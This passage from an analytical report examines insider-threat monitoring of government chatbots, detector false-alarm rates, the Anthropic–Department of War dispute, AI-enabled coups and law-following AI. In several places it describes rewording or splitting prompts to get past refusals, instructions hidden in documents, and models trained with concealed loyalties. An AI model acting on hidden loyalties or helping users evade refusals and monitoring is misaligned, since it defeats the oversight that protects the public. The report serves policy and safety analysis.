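The rules on analysing this material are looser. In Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat*, Michael Crosland of the monitoring company DTEX Systems points out that CNSSD 504 makes anomaly detection and profiles of each user's normal behaviour optional. Crosland wants both made mandatory. His company would presumably benefit from that, but he is right that recording a warning sign achieves little if no person or program looks for it.

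Two gaps in coverage matter for language models. Agencies don't have to monitor users this closely on unclassified networks, although some do, and GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users are on those networks. According to the guide, agencies have also had difficulty installing monitoring software on some networks for Special Access Programs. Extending GenAI.mil to those programmes, as planned, could therefore put a model where monitoring is least complete.

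The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter 2026-01* (2026) summarises the insider threat duties of companies with cleared staff. They need a written plan, a senior official in charge, a way to gather and report warning signs, and yearly training. The letter, dated May 2026, doesn't mention generative AI. A contractor could reasonably treat a suspicious prompt as a warning sign, but the letter gives no guidance on which prompts are suspicious. In August 2025, James Shappell, who directs the agency's insider threat analysis centre, described its own efforts to detect threats earlier with AI while keeping a "human in the loop" (reported by MeriTalk).

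### What a conversation reveals

CNSSD 504 is older than today's chatbots, but its requirement to capture chat seems to cover them. On a monitored classified computer, keystroke recording would capture the prompt and screen capture the answer. The platform can also keep its own record, as GenAI.mil does by saving chat histories. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that by May its 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts. At one minute per prompt, reading them all would take one person about 475 working years, so software has to do most of the review.

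A file log might show that an engineer opened a report on a power station at 10:14. A conversation log could show that the engineer then asked which component has no spare, how long a replacement would take and who would notice the failure first. A maintenance planner might ask all of these questions, but if the engineer has nothing to do with maintenance, a supervisor ought to find out why the engineer asked them.

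The conversation also shows what the user didn't know, what the model refused and how the user reworded the request. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends grouping similar prompts and labelling their apparent intent to spot attempts to get round safeguards or a rapid move towards high-risk requests. This might catch someone who splits a dangerous project into separate requests, because the log keeps them together.

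Conversation logs can also supply information missing from file logs. If retrieval software opens documents under its own account, the file log may show only the software, and investigators would need the conversation to learn who requested the documents. Agents are harder to monitor because keystroke recording captures the instruction a person gives an agent but not the steps the agent then takes. The Task Force's definition of a user includes a process acting on a person's behalf, so agencies have a basis for logging agents too. When one employee builds an agent and another runs it, the log should include both names.

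A log records a user's purpose only as the user chose to state it, and an insider who expects monitoring can ask the most revealing question on a phone at home.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 17 of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users (1 in 100,000) are malicious, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. All three rates are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody knows the true share of malicious users.

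The detector would flag about 16 of the 17 malicious users, along with about 17,000 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095

or slightly less than 1 in 1,000. If malicious users were ten times as common, the figure would still be only about 1 in 100. For half of all alerts to be correct at the original rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

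An analyst needs to know how many alerts are true, which depends on how rare attackers are as well as on how good the detector is. People tend to overlook the rarity of attackers because a detector that is 95 or 99 per cent accurate sounds reliable. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this mistake the base-rate fallacy and credits Axelsson with pointing it out for intrusion detection.

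An agency can add a second stage, in which a person or another program reviews each alert using more evidence. The table's figures rest on the assumption that this stage keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones. The agency can also monitor a smaller group.

| Who the agency monitors | Malicious users | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
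| All 1.7 million users, one stage | 17 | 16 | 17,000 | 0.1% |
| All 1.7 million users, two stages | 17 | 15 | 170 | 8% |
| 2,000 specialists, same rate of malice | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 specialists, 1 in 1,000 malicious | 2 | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |

Second-stage review greatly improves monitoring, but it misses one more malicious user. The improvement depends on using different evidence in the second stage, such as the person's job or travel records. A second review based only on the same log will probably repeat many of the first stage's mistakes.

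Limiting dangerous abilities to the few people who need them also lets an agency concentrate its monitoring on those people. A security office can properly investigate 20 people, but not 17,000. Monitoring a smaller group doesn't make each alert more trustworthy, however, unless malicious people are more common in that group.

### How detectors perform in tests

Researchers usually test insider-threat detectors on CERT, a collection of simulated office logs. In one version, 70 of about 1,000 employees are malicious insiders, which is 7,000 times the rate assumed above. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) uses a version with five malicious insiders among 4,000 users, which is still 125 times the assumed rate.

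*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested several detectors on the 1,000-employee version. One that compared each user with their own past behaviour found 89 per cent of the insiders but raised 291 false alarms a day. Another found all of them but raised 12,000 false alarms a day. Combining several signals cut the false alarms to 1.5 a day but found only 46 per cent of the insiders.

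If false alarms rose in proportion to the number of users, even that detector, with its low false-alarm rate, would produce about 2,550 a day on GenAI.mil. The total would reach 17,000 within a week, and the detector would still miss more than half of the insiders. The assumptions in the base-rate calculation are therefore, if anything, too favorable to the detector.

The same study then tested detectors on 1.05 billion real logins collected over 58 days, during which a red team had carried out practice attacks. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, none of the detectors it had tried on CERT found any attacks. Adding a neural network produced one useful alert, which covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. This is the best evidence here that success on simulated data may not carry over to real data. It is limited because login records contain much less information than a full set of office logs,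 and because a red team moving between computers behaves differently from an employee who misuses their own account.

Other studies report better results on easier tests. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) cut false alarms on CERT from about 80 a day to 6, but wrongly describes CERT as data from a real company. In *Development of a smart personnel security system using machine learning*, Bilychenko, Kasianova and colleagues report a perfect score for one detector. They tested it on 19 simulated users, of whom about 13 were insiders and only about six were innocent. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent person in ten would have a 53 per cent chance of flagging none of six.

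Simulated workplace logs are also too tidy to be realistic. In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated the realism of log entries from 1 to 5, and the CERT dataset averaged 1.78. The researchers built a new dataset by using AI agents to simulate the staff of three small organisations. They trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on the new data, where three flagged every record as an attack. Those three failed to transfer even from one simulation to another.

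Real organisations differ at least as much. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that each has its own roles and habits, that people's normal behaviour changes over time, and that telling misuse from unusual but legitimate work requires knowing the person's current task. For example, a logistics officer whose unit is about to deploy may have good reason to start opening unfamiliar files late at night.

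A detector may also react more to who someone is than to what they do. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied detectors that flag days that a language model predicts poorly. A simulated insider's days of misuse scored higher than the same person's normal days 68 per cent of the time. This rose to 85 per cent when the score ignored profile details such as job and personality and counted only behaviour. People with unusual jobs, who are common on classified networks, could therefore attract alerts because of their jobs alone.

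Language models may be more useful as second-stage reviewers. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten of them on 51 days of records from a simulated company. During a period when nobody had done anything wrong, most of the models flagged one of the 48 employees, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. One in 48 would be about 35,000 people on GenAI.mil.

Each model then reviewed the people it had flagged in the main test, using their full activity and messages. Llama narrowed its 41 suspects to three, including both insiders. The third was Chris, an employee whose account one of the insiders had taken over after a phone call. Eight of the ten models wrongly treated Chris as a suspect. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified him as the victim, because the login came from an unfamiliar device while he was working normally on his own device.

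A second stage can therefore remove most false alerts, but some of the rest may look very convincing. The test included only two insiders, so it can't show how many a reviewer would miss.

These datasets record activity such as logins, files and emails, and none of the studies tested a detector on people's conversations with a chatbot. Conversations may plausibly reveal catastrophic misuse better than these records do, because few users have any reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily. This needs testing on a network where some people's jobs require them to ask such questions.

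Monitoring is more reliable when people are already under suspicion for another reason. If colleagues' reports led to a group in which one person in 100 was malicious, about half the alerts from the detector in the base-rate calculation would be correct. The Task Force's guide describes employees who admitted only after an arrest that they had noticed something odd about a colleague. Some hadn't thought it important, and others didn't want to be a "snitch". Persuading such people to speak up earlier might do more good than improving the algorithm.

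### What monitoring costs

Executive Order 13587 forbids the bodies it created from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing. But software that records every keystroke will record an employee asking a model whether an order is legal, or how to write to an inspector general. Senator Chuck Grassley worried that the insider threat programme could become a way to crack down on whistleblowers, and in 2014 FBI officials walked out of a Senate briefing on the subject after about ten minutes.

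It is uncertain how much monitoring deters employees from speaking up, because nobody can count the complaints they were too afraid to make. This effect matters a good deal for catastrophic misuse, because an official who tries to seize power unlawfully may control the monitoring office, and monitoring that keeps subordinates silent protects that official.

The logs are a valuable target. The guide advises agencies to classify monitoring data as highly as the most sensitive system it came from, store it separately and have somebody check on the analysts who read it. Conversation logs need this even more than file logs do, because they may contain secrets from several compartments and the questions analysts ask the model reveal what an agency doesn't know. An insider who could read the logs might not need the documents. Insider threat offices can have insiders too, as the case of Nathan Laatsch,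 who worked with his agency's insider threat division, shows.

False alerts also intrude on innocent people's privacy. To resolve an alert, investigators may consult personnel files, and the guide's list of useful records includes performance reviews, pay deductions and mental health records. Crosland recommends hiding names until an analyst has a reason to see them. This would reduce bias, although in a small office a job title and a few prompts may be enough to identify someone.

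Finally, monitoring gives staff another reason to use unapproved tools. Some already find the government's models slow, and an employee who expects a security officer to read a clumsy or embarrassing question may ask a public chatbot instead. The agency then has no record of the question, which may reveal sensitive information.

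## Can anyone outside check how an isolated model is used?

Monitoring works only if the people who read the logs want to stop misuse. A commander or senior official may decide who gets an account, which of the model's refusals to relax and who runs the monitoring office. Such an official could ask the model to rank army officers by how likely they are to resist an unlawful order. The official would have the necessary clearance and could call it a review of morale. An analyst who noticed the request would have to report it to somebody who works for the same official.

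Someone outside the chain of command would then have to detect the misuse. On an isolated network, that could be the company that supplied the model, an inspector general, the legislature or the courts, but all of them need information that isolation keeps inside the network. The best evidence of how much a supplier can see comes from Anthropic's legal dispute with the Department of War.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

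According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these limits were in force, the department didn't treat them as a security risk and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

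When the Department of War and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

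Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the limits on its use. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

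Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, although Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

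The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had emailed Amodei about the draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

### Where the two court cases stand

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a different court reviews each designation. That is why two reports from September 2026 were both right, though they seem to contradict each other. The Intercept wrote that a federal judge had overturned the designation, while Vincent quoted Michael as saying that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

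| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Whose sabotage the law guards against | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September |
| Latest position | The August judgment permanently blocks this designation | The designation stands, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

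In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael that came several days after Hegseth's announcement. MeriTalk reports that Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed about the motive. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority focused on what Anthropic does and did not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented,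 arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The prediction relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

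By the start of December, a court had therefore ruled against one designation, but Anthropic was still subject to the other. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Washington panel delayed the effect of its ruling. The delay does little to help Anthropic, because the designation had stayed in force since the court refused to suspend it in April. A higher court could still reverse either decision.

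### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic told the Washington court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, that it has no access to Claude once the model is running on classified systems. The company said it cannot see how anyone uses the model and has no technical means to alter it or switch it off.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to deny having access, since Michael's memo had accused it of being able to disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government had a strong reason to prove that Anthropic did have access, but it didn't do so. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access, and noted that the government had backed away from the accusation.

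Her order also describes how the arrangement works. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or a contractor. Cloud companies and the department test it, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. The model then stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained one. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. The scores presumably stay with the department or its contractors, so an official who controlled those offices would also control the scores.

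Anthropic therefore had no technical way to check whether the department was following the usage policy. The company's remaining influence came from training, because a model can still refuse requests after delivery. The D.C. Circuit relied on this, saying that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One incident in the record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov. A trained refusal might stop the official who wants a ranking of officers, but it wouldn't alert anyone outside.

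Anthropic could still hear about misuse from people, but asking questions was risky. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still counted the episode against the company in his memo. The majority in Washington cited a dispute over an overseas operation as a reason for the department's uncertainty. Other suppliers may now avoid asking how their models are used.

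The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

### What OpenAI says it can see

OpenAI describes a much more active role for itself. It says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, and that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also promises that security-cleared engineers will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke it.

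If this description is accurate, OpenAI could detect signs of misuse that Anthropic could not. A classifier might flag a series of prompts about tracking named Americans, and an engineer on site might hear about a strange project. OpenAI could then change a filter or complain to the department.

It is less clear how much of this reaches anyone outside the department. OpenAI has not explained who receives an alert, whether the alert includes the prompt, or whether any of that information can leave the classified network. A classifier also works from text, so it may miss a request to rank officers that reads like ordinary personnel work. Even a correct alert wouldn't show what the official did with the ranking.

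The cleared staff depend on the government they are supposed to check. It grants their clearances and can withdraw them, need-to-know rules limit what they see, and taking classified evidence to a newspaper would be a crime. Their duties may not include much checking either. The Intercept found that the contract of 27 February sends OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system at sites including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer sent to make the system useful may notice abuse but may lack the time and authority to look for it.

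The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", which might answer some of these questions, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents that The Intercept received about Google and xAI have no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight role, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
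|---|---|---|
| View of users' prompts | None | Its classifiers check use, but it hasn't said who sees the results |
| Power to block a request | Refusals trained in before delivery | Trained refusals, and filters it says it can update |
| Staff with a stated safety role | None described | Cleared safety and alignment researchers |
| Response to a breach | Contractual, if it ever finds out | Contractual, including ending the agreement |
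| Quality of the public evidence | Court finding that the government did not dispute | Company statement and a redacted contract |

Neither arrangement lets the public confirm that a model was not misused. Anthropic couldn't see a breach, so its silence would not be evidence that none had occurred. OpenAI's silence would be slightly more informative, but there could still have been misuse that the classifiers missed or that the people who knew about it weren't allowed to disclose.

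OpenAI says it can update the filters around its model, which is close to the power the department feared Anthropic had. Michael warned on 2 March that Anthropic might alter its model during a war, which Anthropic couldn't do. The department had signed with OpenAI days earlier. If the Washington ruling stands and a supplier's motives don't matter, the department could perhaps call OpenAI a supply-chain risk for blocking a request, so OpenAI may stay independent only as long as the department tolerates it.

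### Who should set the limits?

The department's best argument is that military decisions should be democratically accountable. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Voters can remove a president and courts can stop an unlawful policy, but the public has no equivalent power over a company's chief executive. Other suppliers might also choose limits that Anthropic's supporters would dislike, such as forbidding the use of their models to defend a particular ally.

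A veto could also get people killed, because an officer who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work when it is needed. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the department call them in real time to request exceptions to a limit. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei agrees that such decisions belong to the military and says that Anthropic's two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

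There is little evidence that Anthropic's limits endangered an operation. The company said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission, and Lin found no evidence that it had tried to stop the use its executive had questioned. The argument against a veto is strong when a company can intervene during an operation, but much weaker against written limits that both sides know in advance, because the department can reject those limits and buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted throughout that the department could do this.

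The argument for a supplier's limits starts from the fact that lawful uses are not always acceptable. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, a government may be able to buy people's location records from a data broker without a warrant. When analysts had to read such records themselves, they could follow only a few people. A model could combine location records with other data to build a profile of everyone, without anyone breaking current law.

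OpenAI's contract suggests the department was willing to accept some limit here. Days after signing, the two sides added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, and agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But the ban covers only deliberate monitoring, and it isn't obvious how an outsider would prove intent when the model is used inside a classified network.

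A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for legislation. It binds only that company's customers, lasts until somebody renegotiates it, and reflects the views of people nobody elected. It makes most sense as a temporary limit while Congress decides what the law should be. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If that is right, suppliers may rarely set even temporary limits in the future.

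### AI-enabled coups

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got inside anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

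In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the officials and soldiers who might refuse. They describe three ways that this could happen:

- Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution.
- Someone could give a system a secret loyalty during training, which it would conceal until the right moment.
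- A small group could have sole access to abilities that help with seizing power, such as planning, weapons design or hacking.

Isolation makes all three harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic can't inspect Claude after delivery, and the department does the testing before use. Those tests may protect the department from a disloyal supplier, but they can't protect the public if the department itself is disloyal. An official could also change a model's daily instructions without altering the model.

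Current language models could replace only some of the people a coup needs. They can sort intercepted messages, identify likely opponents, draft orders and write code, but they can't block the door of a parliament. Plotters could therefore do without office staff before they could do without soldiers. That would still be a serious loss of protection, because clerks and analysts often learn of a plan before the soldiers do, and one of them may leak it.

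The argument is speculative, since nobody has carried out a coup with AI replacing the staff. Such a coup is unlikely in a stable democracy in the near future, because leaders also need legitimacy, money and the cooperation of courts and regional governments, and rivals may have capable models of their own. But the ability of staff to refuse orders may still matter, and that protection would be hard to restore after the staff had gone.

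Forethought's report recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, though Michael's stated reason was that it should not rely on one model that might fall behind. Having several suppliers protects against a secret loyalty in one company's model, but it also lets an official try another model when one refuses a request. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

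The report also warns that the heads of AI companies could try to seize power themselves. A company that could see and switch off every model an army uses would be a dangerous insider. This is a good reason not to make the supplier the only outside check.

### Law-following AI

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter similarly propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when users order them. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman" and consider the restraint especially important to require in government work.

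The proposal would address part of the department's complaint, because a model that refused only unlawful requests would allow the department "all lawful uses", and elected legislators would have written the limits. The model would also still refuse unlawful requests after the human staff had left.

One reply is that somebody has to decide what the law is. In the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that agencies treat as binding. If a model always accepted those opinions, a president could get it to comply by obtaining a favorable memo, but if it sometimes rejected them, its refusals could override the government's lawyers, possibly during a battle. The most workable compromise is probably to have the model refuse only clearly illegal orders, such as to fire on peaceful protesters or arrest legislators to stop a vote, although a shrewd official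 would avoid describing a request in those terms.

The model also has to rely on the information it receives. An official could describe protesters as armed attackers, or divide the plan among several agents so that each one's task is legal. Human staff can be deceived in the same ways, but they can see events for themselves and talk to each other. A law-following model also would not prevent legal surveillance, which was one of Anthropic's two concerns.

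A developer could show publicly that its model refuses unlawful orders, but nobody outside could confirm that the isolated, classified version still does. An official might have asked for a less restrictive version or had someone train it to stop refusing. Law-following AI therefore depends on an inspector who can test the model where it runs.

### Inspectors general and Congress

The department's inspector general is the most natural candidate to check how an isolated model is used. The office has staff with clearances and the legal power to demand records. Its audit of Advana shows that it can examine an AI system from the inside, since it found that access records were missing, which no supplier or journalist could have discovered. The office could also run test prompts on a classified model and compare the logs with what users were supposed to be doing.

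But the inspector general works within the department. The law lets the defence secretary stop an audit or investigation that involves operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must report that decision to Congress within 30 days.

Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required advance notice, but did not reinstate them. An inspector general investigating the president's allies would know about this precedent.

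Congress is more independent, because the executive can't dismiss its members. It can withhold money, call witnesses and write the rules that "all lawful uses" refers to. But it mostly learns about classified work from the department. For the most sensitive Special Access Programs, the defence secretary may limit reports to the senior members of the defence committees. Those members can't freely consult outside experts about what they hear, and few legislators could tell from a briefing whether a model's safeguards work.

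The Anthropic case shows how little a required notice can contain. Under section 3252, the defence secretary may designate a company only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must give congressional committees the basis for the designation. Lin found that Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered.

Some legislators want to change that law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing, mentions a defence bill that would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. The bill would make it safer for a supplier to insist on limits or ask how the department is using its model, but it wouldn't let the supplier or Congress see the prompts.

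Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's role, including Michael's memo and the emails, came out in court. That happened because Anthropic knew the department had harmed it and was able to sue. A person on a secret list usually doesn't know they are on it, so they don't sue.

A more direct remedy would be to keep a second copy of the conversation logs under the inspector general's control and let a few cleared congressional staff read samples. If even that seemed too risky, the system could send Congress only a short digital fingerprint of each day's log, from which nobody could reconstruct the prompts. If an official later altered the log, it would no longer match its fingerprint, and investigators could detect the change. They still wouldn't know about conversations the system had never logged, so someone independent would also have to make unannounced checks that logging was switched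 on.

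## Can isolation stand in for other safeguards?

Refusals, monitoring and outside inspection all cost money and interfere with legitimate work. If isolation made a government model safe enough, an agency could do without some of them. Several officials and researchers hold roughly this view, mostly about refusals and the limits AI companies set for their customers.

### The argument for substitution

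Different people defend different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Outsiders cannot reach an isolated model.
2. The government has vetted everyone who can.
3. Agencies can trace what users do and hold them responsible.
4. Refusals therefore matter less on an isolated network than on a public chatbot.

The first two premises appear in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025), a report for the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Stiles and Netessine discuss "preference constraints", their term for built-in rules that make a model decline certain requests. They accept that people get round these rules on civilian chatbots by rewording their prompts, but consider such manipulation "less of a concern" on military networks, where firewalls already divide up information and admit only cleared staff. They add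 that agencies must still work out when the constraints are useful and when they are too weak to protect sensitive information. The passage is mainly about leaks, so it gives less support to the idea that agencies can worry less about a cleared user who wants help with an attack.

Emil Michael defended the third premise during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, adding that any unlawful use would be "on us". President Trump took a similar view in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). He attributed public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" and made commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

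Some of this thinking appears in government agreements and draft contract terms. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift ordinary users' guardrails for their unclassified Pentagon work. The General Services Administration drafted a clause for civilian purchases under which an AI system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies (GSA).

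OpenAI rejects isolation as a substitute for other safeguards, at least on classified networks. It says it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, and it criticises other laboratories for weakening theirs and relying mainly on usage policies. This doesn't necessarily contradict Axios's account, because the two concern different networks and "guardrails" can mean either written rules or technical filters.

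### Are outsiders really shut out?

The first premise is mostly true, and it is the best reason to isolate a model. Marine Corps Times quotes Caspi, an outside commentator, on the isolation of Ask Sage, an AI platform the army uses. He compared a hijacked system to an insider who is "sitting in one room" and can't leave or carry anything out. This describes a hijacked program well, but a human insider can leave the room. Of the four paths to harm, isolation leaves open the one where a user carries the model's answer out.

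Outsiders can also influence an isolated model by hiding instructions in documents that somebody later brings onto the network. Stiles and Netessine themselves warn about this. Yorkman and Reith, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, are more worried in *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (2025), where they write that manipulated prompts pose "significant risks" to the Department of Defense, such as convincing but false intelligence reports.

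A defender of substitution could reasonably reply that stricter refusals would do little against a false report, because a request to summarise intelligence is harmless and no sensible model would decline it. On this view, hidden instructions are a reason to track where information comes from, but not evidence that an isolated model needs the same refusals as a public one.

### Is vetting enough?

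The second premise is weakest for GenAI.mil, the largest deployment. It runs on the department's unclassified network, where many users have no clearance. Stiles and Netessine limit their conclusion to classified networks.

More thorough vetting would not be enough either. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated soldier on active duty with the US Army's special forces, shot himself just before his Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (PBS, *Generative AI used to help plan Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*, 2025), and the local sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer" (Tucker, *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI*). A special forces soldier may already have known a good deal about explosives, so the sheriff's remark is weak evidence of how much the chatbot helped.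 The case is better evidence that a long record of trusted service doesn't rule out an attack.

In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody objects that chatting with a model every day makes people careless about what they tell it, and that training can't prevent this across millions of interactions. Players of the video game War Thunder have repeatedly posted restricted military material on its forums to win arguments about weapons. Cody's objection is a good one about leaks, but it has little to do with deliberate misuse.

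The best reply is that armed forces already trust their personnel with rifles, explosives and aircraft. It seems odd to let a pilot carry live bombs but stop a model from telling her how they work. Vetting also only has to make malicious users rare, not eliminate them.

But armed forces don't rely on vetting alone to control weapons. They lock and count them, issue them for particular tasks and, for nuclear weapons, apply the two-person rule. A pilot also gets bombs because her job requires them, whereas a permissive model that explains how to grow a pathogen gives her a dangerous ability that nobody decided she should have. The comparison with weapons therefore supports giving people help that matches their duties much more than it supports removing refusals for everyone on the network.

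### Does tracing deter people?

Tracing probably deters many insiders, because most people want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. It works less well against someone who doesn't expect to survive, as Livelsberger's case suggests. It also mostly identifies attackers after the event, since detectors struggle to pick out a rare attacker in advance. That may be soon enough for investigators to recover a stolen file before a foreign government reads it, but it is too late to prevent a mass killing.

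Michael's remark that unlawful use would be "on us" refers to the department as an institution. An institution can accept blame for a member's actions, but that doesn't make the member easier to stop. If the user is the official who controls the logs, the department may never even be blamed.

A defender of isolation could propose keeping detection and dropping refusals. A classifier would flag a worrying request and send it to a security officer, while the model answered it without delay. Claude Gov's risk scores, which can't block anything, already work a little like this. This would not obstruct honest users, and it might catch a spy who needs weeks to collect what he wants.

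For the most dangerous subjects, however, the officer would see the alert too late, because the user would already have read the answer. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) suggests a more selective version, in which the department would decide which requests a model should block, redirect to a safer answer or report to a commander at once. The department would also develop models that recognise patterns suggesting insider risk. A model might refer a question about a colleague's travel plans to a supervisor, but it would not answer a request to make a virus spread more easily until somebody had checked the reason for it.

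### What could the insider do without the government's model?

Marginal risk is the harm a tool makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Those who think isolation can replace other safeguards can argue that a government model adds very little marginal risk, because an insider can go home and use another tool.

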